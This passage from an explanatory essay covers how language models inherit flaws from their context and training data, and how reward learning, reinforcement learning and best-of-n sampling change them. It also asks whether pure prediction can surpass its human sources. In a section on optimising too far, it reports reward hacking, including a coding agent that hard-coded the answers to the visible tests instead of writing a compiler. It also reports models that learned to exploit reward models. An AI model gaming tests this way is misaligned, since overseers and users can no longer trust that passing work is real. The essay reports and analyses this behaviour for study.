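| Formatted string with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 0.1% | 215.5 |

In the example of careful and careless programmers, a function is only 1.7 times as likely to contain an error after one bug as after one correct function. General carelessness does not easily explain ratios ranging from 8 to 215, but more specific habits might. Some programmers mark every string as a formatted one whether or not it has blanks to fill, so three of these strings in a row are good evidence that a fourth will follow. Ding and colleagues did not check whether one type of fault makes other types more common,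 as it should if the model infers that the programmer is careless. The study is also correlational, and files with faults may differ in other ways that make them harder to complete. Most of the model's faults appeared without the same fault in the context, and the shares that did follow one ranged from 1% to 35%.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. The researchers gave seven models the code that came before each of 546 buggy lines and compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy line and the corrected one. OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced the corrected line exactly in 27.7% of cases and the buggy line exactly in 27.8%. Across all seven models, completions closer to the fix were about as common as completions closer to the bug. Despite its title, the study did not test whether models match the quality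 their context implies.

The context in that study ends before the bug, so the models have no visible mistake to match. The exact copies suggest that the models had seen both versions of the file in training. About 77% of the fixes in the collection change a single line, so the code before it is usually the same in both versions and cannot indicate which one should follow. The models therefore reproduce the mix of buggy and fixed code in their training data, as the inheritance view predicts. An earlier experiment by Asare and colleagues had a similar result. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot repeated known security flaws about 33% of the time and wrote the fix 25% of the time, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

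Studies of faulty code therefore need to separate what a model learned in training from the prompt's influence. He, Zhang and Cai (2026) reviewed 114 papers in *Bridging Generation and Training* and listed the two as separate contributors, alongside others such as the model's architecture and the sampling method. They write that the field still needs controlled attribution, meaning experiments that isolate one cause.

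### Newer models

The models in these code experiments date from 2021 to 2024. More recent models still copy faults from their context, but not under all conditions. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (*Coding in a Bubble?*, 2026) built 3,683 cases of code that works in isolation but breaks a requirement of the program it is moved into. They asked four models to adapt the code to that program. The best, Kimi-K2, fixed 52.47% of the faults, and the models often copied the faulty part into their output.

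One of their examples concerns status flags, which a program should combine with a bitwise "or" operator. The borrowed code used a plus sign, which gives the right result for some flags but not for others. GPT-4o assigned nearly all its probability to keeping the plus. When the researchers replaced the plus with a blank, the model filled in the right operator. It also corrected the operator when they replaced the plus with a minus, even though a minus is a more obvious mistake and therefore stronger evidence of a careless author. In this case the model seems to have copied the plus because it looked right in a function whose name contained "add".

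Experiments on written-out reasoning also show partial recovery. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that planting errors in models' reasoning as they solved mathematics problems lowered success rates by an average of 78.1% in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% in larger ones. The exception was DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length and recovered much better. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made the model continue from there. The model still reached the right answer 72% of the time, either by passing over the error (45.3%) or by correcting it (26.9%), and carried the error through to a wrong answer in the remaining 27.8%.

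An error in a chain of reasoning can make the answer wrong because later steps depend on it, even if the model infers nothing about who is writing. The Codex experiment avoided that problem by placing its bugs in unrelated functions, and none of these newer studies repeats that design. Current models can ignore or repair a flawed context, especially after training that rewards correct answers. It is still uncertain how much a sloppy file lowers the quality of what they add to it.

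### Labelling the good text

If a model writes at the level its context implies, developers can try to supply a context that implies high quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposed labelling the training code by quality and then putting the high-quality label before each prompt.

Korbak and colleagues tested this kind of labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). While training small language models from scratch, they scored each piece of text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. In separate tests, they scored text for offensive language, personal information and compliance with a Python style guide. Of the five training methods they compared, labelling offered the best trade-off, cutting the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten while the models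 did about as well on ordinary language tasks. Labelling also keeps the poorer text in the corpus, which helped in the *Introspective X Training* experiments.

Codex wrote more bugs even though its prompt asked for correct code. A request may not work as well as a label because, to a base model, a request is just more text, and it affects the output only through the kinds of text that followed similar requests in the corpus. In the earlier example of the programmers, the expected error rate was 26.4% when the context contained one bug. If careful and careless authors are equally likely to add the comment "this code must be correct", the comment gives no evidence about the author and the rate stays at 26.4%. If careful authors are three times as likely to add it, the rate falls to about 22%. Even a comment that only careful authors write would lower the rate only to 5%, because careful authors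 make mistakes too.

A label gets its meaning from a judge who applied it throughout the training data, and it describes the text that is about to come. Suppose that the judge marks 90% of correct functions as good and also, by mistake, 10% of buggy ones, whoever wrote them. A model that has learned what the label means will then write a bug after it only 3.8% of the time, even with the earlier bug still in the context:

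0.264 × 0.10 / (0.264 × 0.10 + 0.736 × 0.90) ≈ 0.038

With no context, the rate is 2.3%. Both rates are lower than the careful author's 5%, because the label selects the better functions from every author instead of selecting an author. People who add words like "masterpiece" to an image generator's prompt rely on similar labels, but nobody applied those labels consistently.

The bugs that remain in the calculation are ones the judge missed, so a model that follows the label perfectly will still produce bugs of that kind. The label can also only favour code that the model already gives some probability, so asking for the good label will not help if a problem is so hard that the model never produces a correct solution.

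Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples in which a good answer reliably follows each request, so an ordinary request comes to work somewhat like a label marking the text after it as good. On this view, a chatbot's helpful assistant is another author whose text the model has learned to continue.

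## The view that modern systems are optimised for quality

A model can imitate a helpful assistant only if somebody has written example replies. Reinforcement learning does not need those examples, because it can make a high-scoring answer common even if it was rare in the data. People who think that modern systems are optimised for quality see this as the main reason these systems write working code and useful replies, and they regard "it only predicts text" as out of date.

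Kelsey Piper argues for this view in an essay in The Argument. Piper gave GPT-2, an old base model, the words "who was the president in 1880 answer in iambic pentameter", and it continued with a muddled story about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot answered in clumsy verse that was plainly an attempt to do as Piper had asked, even though the training data probably contain few or no history questions answered in that metre. Piper attributes almost all of chatbots' intelligent behaviour to the training that follows next-token prediction, and describes a chatbot as a machine for finding the response that its creators would most approve of.

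The comparison with GPT-2 can't show which part of the later training matters, because GPT-2 is also much smaller than a current model, and supervised fine-tuning alone would teach a model to answer questions. OpenAI made a better comparison in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company's contractors judged outputs from models at successive stages. They liked GPT-3, the base model, least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the model after supervised fine-tuning, and they liked the model after reinforcement learning best. In direct comparisons, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with example answers in its prompt 71% of the time.

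### Turning people's choices into a reward

To build the reward model, OpenAI asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking shows which response the contractor preferred in every possible pair, so ranking four responses gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer OpenAI replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer response A to response B:

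P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. When response A leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training then raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the other, making a larger change when the model had given that choice a lower probability.

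This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a base model, applied to choices between answers instead of words. It is therefore also an imitator, but of people's judgements. This matters for the argument that a perfect imitator scores the average of its sources, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. The limit is now how well the judges can tell answers apart. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

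In a 2024 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check". It measures what looks good to raters, which can differ from a correct solution. Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with a real objective in an open-ended domain, since it is hard to define winning when the task is to summarise an article or tell a joke.

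### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Mathematics and programming do have something like winning, because many answers can be checked. The usual verifiable reward, as defined in Pang, Cao and Luo's *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), is 1 if the final answer extracted from the response matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed account of training with such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It produced R1-Zero by training a base model, without any supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics, programming, science and logic questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them. It also used no reward models at this stage because it had seen the model being trained learn to exploit them.

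The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares a model's answers with one another:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16, sampled at temperature 1.
2. A program scores each answer. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
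4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by too much in one update.

Suppose that only correctness counts. The advantages then depend on how many of the 16 answers are right:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
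|---|---|---|
| 0 | no correct answers | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no wrong answers |

When only one answer to a hard question succeeds, the algorithm strongly reinforces it. If all the answers fail or all succeed, none is better than the average, so the algorithm learns nothing from the reward.

Each training step used 32 questions and 512 answers, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek did not show the model examples of this checking during the run or score it directly. But the base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning from the web, including answers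 written by OpenAI's models, so the habit may not have been new.

Qualities outside the reward did not improve in the same way. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples and then added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the mixing from getting worse during training but slightly lowered scores on code.

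### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Developers call the starting model the reference model and usually penalise moving away from it. For one prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to output y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. Training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

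The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The second sum is the divergence D(π‖π_ref). It averages over the model's own outputs, whereas the divergence in likelihood training averages over the data. The model can therefore drop any output at a finite penalty, and the penalty becomes infinite only if the model produces something that the reference model never would.

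*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible π. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z π*(y) for the product gives

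J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Training multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. With β = 0.25, the multipliers are e⁴, e² and 1, or about 54.6, 7.39 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 5.46, 4.43 and 0.30, which total 10.19. Dividing by this total gives new probabilities of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.03.

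| Model | A | B | C | Expected reward | Divergence in nats | J at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimum | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.42 |

Always giving the best answer, A, earns the most reward, but the penalty for departing from the reference model cancels nearly all of the gain. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the optimal probabilities of the three answers stay close to the reference, at 0.17, 0.63 and 0.19. When β is 0.1, the probability of A reaches 0.96.

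Real training runs only approximate this optimum. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which would give a correct answer a multiplier of e¹⁰⁰⁰, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's movement away from the base model but didn't limit how far it could eventually move.

### What the reward decides and what it leaves alone

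In the example, training made A, the reference model's least common answer, the most common. Careful sampling could not have done that, because a temperature of 0.5 would have cut A from 10% to 2%. With the rewards of A and C swapped, the same procedure would make C more common and nearly eliminate A. The reward determines which answer becomes more common, and in this sense the trained model is no longer matching its data.

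But the formula still includes the reference probability. If two answers earn the same reward, their multipliers are equal, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. A reward for correct final answers, for example, would leave the balance between clear and muddled correct solutions as earlier training set it. This is true only at the exact optimum, and R1-Zero's language mixing shows that properties outside the reward can drift. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, any finite multiplier leaves it at zero.

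According to Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, some of Piper's readers similarly objected that the later stages are only extra layers on a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. One commenter argued that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution of predictions and that nearly all the information in the system comes from the base model. Under the formula, training does shift a distribution, but "merely" is hard to defend when a large enough shift can raise an answer's probability from 10% to 96%.

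In practice softmax keeps every probability above zero, so learning depends on whether good answers are common enough to be sampled. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 1.6% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every advantage is zero in groups without a correct answer, so the hardest problems contribute almost nothing to learning from the reward.

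The formula also treats each answer's probability as something that can be adjusted separately, but a network uses the same parameters for every question. A model that learns to check its work on easier problems may therefore become more likely to solve a harder one that it never solved in training. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning adds abilities in this way.

### Picking the best of n

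Best-of-n sampling raises the reward without any training. A program generates n outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. With the three answers above and n = 4, the program returns A if at least one of the four samples is A, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). It returns C only if all four samples are C, which happens less than 1% of the time. With n = 16, it returns A 81% of the time.

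As in the formula, best-of-n sampling cannot select an answer that the model never generates. It requires n outputs for every prompt, whereas reinforcement learning is done once and changes the model permanently.

If no two outputs tie, the divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling is

log n − (n − 1)/n

That is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Each further 2.3 nats takes about ten times as many samples, so selection soon requires a lot of compute.

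Developers can also train a model on selected outputs. While building R1, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each of many reasoning questions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then fine-tuned its base model on these and about 200,000 other examples with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A model trained this way reproduces the quality of its data, but the developers set that quality by filtering for correctness.

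### Optimising too far

A reward only approximates what people want, and if a model is optimised hard enough for it, a higher reward may no longer mean better output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

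The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the initial model, and a and b as constants fitted to each case, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose its form from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The peak was higher with larger proxies and with more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The divergence penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It did not improve the score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

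Random error in the proxy would explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real and half is noise. True quality would still keep rising under those assumptions, so the fall in the gold score must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may reward extra length even when an answer is already far too long. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

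The effect does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

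√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on.

The best gold scores in the experiments fitted √(log M) closely, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. Returns diminish fast under either fit. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a language model against the proxies, so they don't show how well the law describes reinforcement learning.

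DeepSeek encountered the problem in a real training run. Its helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, another of its models, rather than by people. As training against this reward model continued, the reward rose while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. Over that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and its programming results also improved, so a limited amount of optimisation against an imperfect judge was evidently useful.

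Rewards computed by a program avoid a reward model's errors but can still miss part of what the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, and more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap for any agent. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for longer programs.

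This experiment measured search against tests and did not change the models' parameters. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad because a program whose parts do not yet fit together may just be unfinished. Some cases are clearer, such as an agent that was asked to write a compiler and produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the visible test inputs in a table and returned the stored answers.

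## Whether prediction alone can surpass its sources

A reward adds a measure of quality from outside the training data. Without one, a model learns only from other people's text. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that such a model need not be limited to the ability of the best of those people, because predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it.

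One example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer of an entry picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and puts the product, 8,633, first. A predictor is given 8,633 and has to work out that 89 comes next. When the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes in a reasonable time.

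Some ordinary text is harder to predict than to write for a similar reason. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and the researchers only had to observe those results to write it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 blog post, borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares in which doctors write up cases of a new disease they do not understand. They record only that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. To predict such records very well, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

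The argument shows that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text, but not that training gets that far. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers. Some readers objected to the essay's claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", because people can always get better at what they do, so being a human has no fixed difficulty either. Yudkowsky affirmed a narrower reading, that a predictor as able as a human would still have room to improve. A task can leave unlimited room for improvement even if every network trained on it so far is a crude imitator, and another reader pointed out that the essay argues only about the training task, while its title makes a claim about what GPTs are.

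The quality of the sampled output would depend on what the text records. Given a new product in the format of the list, a perfect predictor would write the prime factors, which the list's author could not have worked out from the product alone. This is compatible with the proof that a perfect imitator scores the average of its sources, because the list's author chose the factors before computing the product and so is right every time. The same predictor would usually answer wrongly when asked a question that people usually get wrong. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who can guess which mistakes someone will make and performs them on stage. The audience hears those mistakes even if the actress is much cleverer than the character.

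Chess shows how predicting an error differs from making one. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict whether a person was about to blunder, given the position and some information about the players and the game. It was right up to 71.7% of the time. The network doesn't play moves itself, but a model that used the same knowledge to generate games by sampling likely human moves would make blunders too.

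### Learning chess from weak players

Chess is a good test of whether a predictor can outdo its sources, because every player has a rating. Zhang and colleagues used records from the free server Lichess, which hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. These limits are far apart, since a player rated 1500 should score roughly 95% against one rated 1000.

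The researchers gave the networks each game as a string of characters that recorded the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. To choose a move, a network continued the record of the current game, and it lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each network played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had already rated on Lichess at 1552, 1842 and 2142.

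The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays its most probable move. Elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. Both models outplayed their sources only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games played at temperature 0.001 by the model trained on the weakest players. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and compared them with the move played, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The low-temperature move was better by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. It matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared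 with 22.6% at temperature 1. The model played better than everyone in its training data but still missed Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and that a low temperature removes many of these blunders.

### A vote among the sources

This works because a low temperature acts as a majority vote, and the right answer can win even if most sources are wrong. Suppose 40% of sources answer a question correctly and the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers. Each wrong answer then has a probability of only 10%, compared with 40% for the right one.

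If 50% of sources instead share one misconception, 40% are right and the remaining 10% give some other wrong answer, the misconception wins. A model that matches its sources would be right this often in the two cases:

| Temperature | Right when errors scatter | Right when half share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

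The right answer needs only a small lead over each wrong one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote can succeed even when every source knows nothing about most subjects. For example, ten specialists might each know a different tenth of the questions and guess among ten possible answers on the rest. Each specialist is right 19% of the time. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so across the group the right answer has a probability of 19% and each wrong one has 9%. A model that learns these probabilities and always gives the most probable answer is therefore right every time.

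The vote does not even need several people, since a single source who makes random slips can be outvoted by their own better answers.

The vote can therefore improve a chess model only if weak players make different mistakes. Human games seem to fit this. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that predicts the moves of players at different levels. When its first prediction is wrong, it is usually still a reasonable alternative, and the model tends to favour sensible moves even where the player made a serious error. Any particular blunder is rare, so it is seldom the most likely move.

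Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why their third model failed. They sampled a million games from each dataset, took the positions that occurred more than 100 times and measured how evenly the players' choices spread over the legal moves. The spread was widest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and narrowest in the games of those rated up to 1500. On their account, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players would share more of their remaining weaknesses, and voting cannot remove weaknesses that most of the voters share.

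The measurement is only indirect evidence for this. Positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, and a wide spread can mean that several moves are equally good. The two successful models both stopped at about 1500, so a simpler explanation may be that a network of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much further whatever its training data. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

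Zhang and colleagues found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This is an improvement over ordinary sampling, but they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so it remains unclear whether the models surpassed them. They also say their results give no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised.

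### Combining what different people know

People often share misconceptions, so a predictor that relied only on majority vote would repeat them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls majority voting "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outdo its sources. In skill selection, the model gives the answer of whichever sources know the subject. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from several sources to answer a question none of them could answer.

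To test all three, the researchers took a collection of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept its structure but replaced the names with invented ones, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They then created simulated experts, each with a partly wrong copy of the facts. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences giving, for instance, a person's birthplace. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2 in most experiments, on these paragraphs and had it complete unfinished sentences.

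In the denoising test, each expert got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The right answer stood out because the researchers drew each wrong answer at random from names of the same type, though real mistakes are rarely scattered so widely. If there are 100 wrong countries to choose from, about 20 of the 100 experts will name the right one, while each wrong country will get fewer than one vote on average.

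An imitator of the geographer and the doctor could beat them both through selection, even when people also write about what they do not know. Suppose one author in ten understands a subject and the other nine share a misconception about it. If the first writes 20 times as much about it as each of the others, the right answer makes up 20 parts in 29, or 69%, of the text, and it also wins the vote. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model trained to match two experts can beat both only if, on balance, each expert writes more where they are better than the other.

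In their simulation, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the researchers varied how strongly experts kept to subjects they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when experts kept more closely to those subjects. But even when this tendency was weakest, an expert who had a subject entirely wrong wrote about it only a fifth as often as one who had it entirely right. That assumption is generous for subjects such as nutrition or economics, which many people write about confidently without expertise.

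Developers can also help by recording who wrote what. *REALM* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and learns the proportions for each annotator. It requires a record of which annotator wrote each label, but nobody has to mark the labels as good or bad. Ordinary imitation treats all annotators as equally reliable, whereas this method can let one careful annotator outweigh several careless ones.

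Generalisation was harder. The test used two-step questions, such as where the founder of a company was born, where one expert knew who founded the company and another knew that person's birthplace. The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, had learned the single facts almost perfectly. It had also seen 80,000 two-step examples, each drawing on a single expert's knowledge. On new questions that combined knowledge from different experts, it was right 34% of the time, while simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20%. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

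When the model could write out the intermediate step, accuracy rose above 60%. It could then name the founder before giving the birthplace, and at least one expert knew each of those facts. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem from generalisation back into selection. A predictor that writes out its reasoning can therefore produce answers that none of its sources knew, even without a reward for correct answers.

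Combining facts in this way could be valuable in research, where two papers may together imply something neither states. But anyone who had read both papers could draw the same conclusion. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model would acquire an ability none of its sources had.

### Tests on real materials and code

A stricter test uses scientific results that postdate a model's training data. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on the November 2024 contents of the Materials Project, a public database. They tested the models on materials added to the database between then and September 2025. The models had to give each material's exact formula from its elements, the desired properties and a description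 of its crystal structure with the composition removed. Both models recovered some of the new materials, and more with 16 attempts than with one.

The researchers attribute this ability to the share of the training data that occurred only once. If 300 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, the next observation has roughly a 30% chance of being something new. A model that matches its data well should therefore assign a similar share of its probability to things it has not seen. The models recovered more new materials when the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed but raised the share whose combination of elements appeared only once. This held when they also fixed the number of different combinations, but not when they trained the models on the same examples for three or five passes.

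Some of the unseen materials that a model proposes are real and others are not. If one plausible candidate in four is real, and the model cannot distinguish it from the rest, the model will produce three false materials for every discovery. In a test on unseen entries from the 2024 database, recovered and false materials increased together.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning to match examples can lead to correct answers outside those examples, though the question contained much of the answer. A material new to the database may also have appeared earlier in a journal. The experiment did not test prediction alone, because both models had already been post-trained. A second round of fine-tuning used reasoning written by Claude Opus 5, a much newer model, but the pattern had appeared before that round.

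Imitation can also fail to bring a model up to the level of its sources. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), researchers fine-tuned coding models on solutions from stronger systems. The score of a student with 7 billion parameters on short Python problems fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on the teacher, and a student with 32 billion parameters also got worse. On harder competition problems, imitation reduced the score from 5.9% to 2.9%, while reinforcement learning with tests on the same material raised it to 7.4%. The competition percentages fit a test of 68 problems. If so, the gain from 5.9% to 7.4% is a single problem, and the comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The losses from imitation are more consistent, appearing with every teacher and at both model sizes.

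### What would decide the matter for large models

Finished AI systems have already gone beyond what people knew. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that in 2026 leading models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. The models also contributed to a construction in which the equations of fluid flow break down in finite time. But developers had trained them with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so we cannot tell from these results what prediction alone would have achieved.

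Having a modern model rediscover an old idea is not enough to show that prediction can surpass its sources, because the model may already know the idea. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was given two rival explanations of the same evidence and asked which one reinterpreted it, as Einstein's account of relativistic mass reinterpreted Lorentz's. It chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the real names were present, but in 48% when they were disguised, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 100% on relativity in both conditions because the formula is recognisable under any names. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) found that telling a modern model to pretend it is living in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

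A better test is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose checking whether such models can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 account of computing machines. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

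The first results are modest. Levine and colleagues took models trained on the old text, showed them a few Python functions as examples, and gave them 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the model received a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses the shift. Performance improved slowly with scale but remained far below that of models trained on the web.

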